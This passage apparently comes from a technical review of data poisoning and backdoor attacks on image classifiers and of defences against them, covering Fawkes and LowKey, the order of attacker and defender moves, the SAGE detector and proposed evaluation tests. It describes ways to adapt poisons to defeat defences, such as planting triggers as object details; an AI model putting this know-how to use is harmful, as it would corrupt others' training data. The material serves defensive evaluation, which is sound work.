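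The usual remedies helped only a little. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression raised the smallest change to 0.60%, about half the clean value, while greyscale and pretrained weights had little effect. He and colleagues also tried adversarial training on VGG-16, this time measuring the smallest change with FGSM. This raised it from 0.58% to 0.71%, far short of the 1.86% for clean data. Training that directly penalises curvature raised it to 1.72%, so a defender who knows to look for the damage can repair it.

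A main-feature defence could pass every accuracy test and still leave a network vulnerable to small changes in the main features. For example, a network that recognises a bird by its wing can still change its answer when the wing's pixels shift slightly.

### Who moves last

Whether the attacker or the defender moves first depends on the attack. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that anyone who releases poisoned pictures must commit to an attack before the trainer responds. Most experiments treat poisoning as a single round, in which the attacker poisons the pictures and the trainer trains on them once. In practice, the trainer can keep the pictures and try again with every new method.

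Fawkes and LowKey are tools that alter people's photographs so that face recognition systems trained on them will fail to recognise new ones. In tests, a standard system misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time and unprotected users 8% of the time. But the tools are public, so a trainer can run them on other people's photographs and teach the network to treat the altered and original versions alike. After this training, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for anyone else. The trainer's job is easier than in ordinary adversarial training because the poison can't be adapted to the new network.

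A trainer who knows nothing about the tools can defeat them by waiting for a newer model. An updated version of Fawkes always defeated the network it targeted but failed against MagFace, a newer system. In this case the trainer didn't need to wait, because MagFace came out a month before the update. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. Switching tools didn't restore users' protection either. When half of a person's photographs were treated with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the targeted network's error rate was 6%.

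The argument is strong for faces, because a photograph taken at 20 still identifies its subject at 30. A trainer can therefore ignore new pictures and rely on old ones that she has learned to handle. The argument is weaker where data go out of date, or where a hospital needs a working classifier before a better method is available. The trainer must also be able to tell when a new method has worked, which normally requires some pictures she can trust.

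The order of moves reverses when the attacker can act after training. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that attacks on test pictures favour the attacker, who can study the network once the trainer has committed to it. A backdoor falls between these two cases. The attacker can't revise the poisoned pictures, but she chooses when to use the trigger, and a better defence developed later can't undo what the network has already done. Deferred Poisoning is worse for the defender because the attacker acts both before and after training. She first poisons the data to weaken the network, then chooses small changes to test pictures that exploit the weakness.

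Publishing a defence also shifts the advantage to the attacker, who can adapt to it if the defender keeps applying it to newly collected pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention that the owners of photographs might regain some of the advantage by giving each user's poison its own secret randomness, so that a trainer who learns to resist one user's poison doesn't automatically resist another's. They regard this as an open problem, and it would not help against a trainer who waits.

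### What a few verified pictures add

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a defender gains from a handful of pictures that an expert has checked, including some confirmed as poisoned. Many defences assume the defender has a large set of pictures known to be clean. Such a set is expensive and often unrealistic to build, because people are bad at spotting clean-label poison. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, cited in *SAGE*, professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that alter features and leave labels intact.

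Because a few dozen verified pictures are too few to train a detector, SAGE trains a feature extractor on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, and uses it to compare each suspect picture with the verified ones. Each verified picture's label counts with weight exp(τ · s), where s is the picture's similarity to the suspect. A higher τ gives the closest matches more influence. With τ = 10, one verified poison at similarity 0.9 outweighs five clean pictures at 0.7, and the suspect scores about 60% for poison.

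The method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images when tested against three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. It kept attack success at or below 5% and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues also found that spreading the clean examples across classes matters more than having many of them. Like other filters, the method suits attacks that poison only a small part of the data.

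Verified poisons would also let a defender test enhancement. She could enhance a confirmed poison and the clean pictures of its class, then check whether the poison had moved closer to the clean pictures or further from them.

### Tests for a main-feature defence

The evaluation should first show that the attack works by training an ordinary network from scratch on exactly the pictures that the attacker releases. The decoy experiment lacked this control. The attacker should also optimise the poison through the whole defence, including its random steps, and the resulting attack should do at least as much damage as the best existing one.

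To test enhancement, the attacker should put the poison in the features that the defence strengthens. Against RIFENet, the attacker could plant false contours that follow the labelled regions. Against a method guided by attention, the attacker could draw a trigger as a detail of the object, such as a marking on a wing. The attacker would run the enhancement while computing the poison and keep the changes that it strengthens. The most informative result is the difference in accuracy between models trained with and without enhancement on the same poisoned set. If accuracy is lower with enhancement, the defence has amplified the poison, as in the two-feature example with a reversed feature.

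A good score would still not show that stronger main features were responsible. The AttentionMix paper compares its way of mixing pictures with others to isolate its effect. Any enhancement method needs a similar control, ideally one that alters the pictures just as much but outside their main features.

Every comparison should include JPEG compression, greyscale and adversarial training, as well as the option of trying all three and keeping the best. If the enhancement uses clean images or a pretrained network, the other defences should have them too. Some of the test images should be larger than CIFAR-10's, because ECLIPSE lost its lead over JPEG on poisoned data when the images were larger. A defence's accuracy on unpoisoned data matters as much as its accuracy on poisoned data, because a defender usually doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the images.

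Some of the poisons used to test a defence should be held out when its settings are chosen. In ECLIPSE, for example, doubling the supply of clean images from 4% to 8% lowered accuracy against SEP from 82.9% to 65.5%, although more clean images ought to make a better purifier. Either the other settings happened to suit 4%, or results vary a lot between runs, and distinguishing the two would require repeated runs.

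Finally, testers should add random noise and small deliberate changes to the test pictures, and compare the defended network with one that had the same defence but clean training data. They should report these scores in a separate column from accuracy on unaltered pictures. RIFENet's results seem to mix the two kinds of score.
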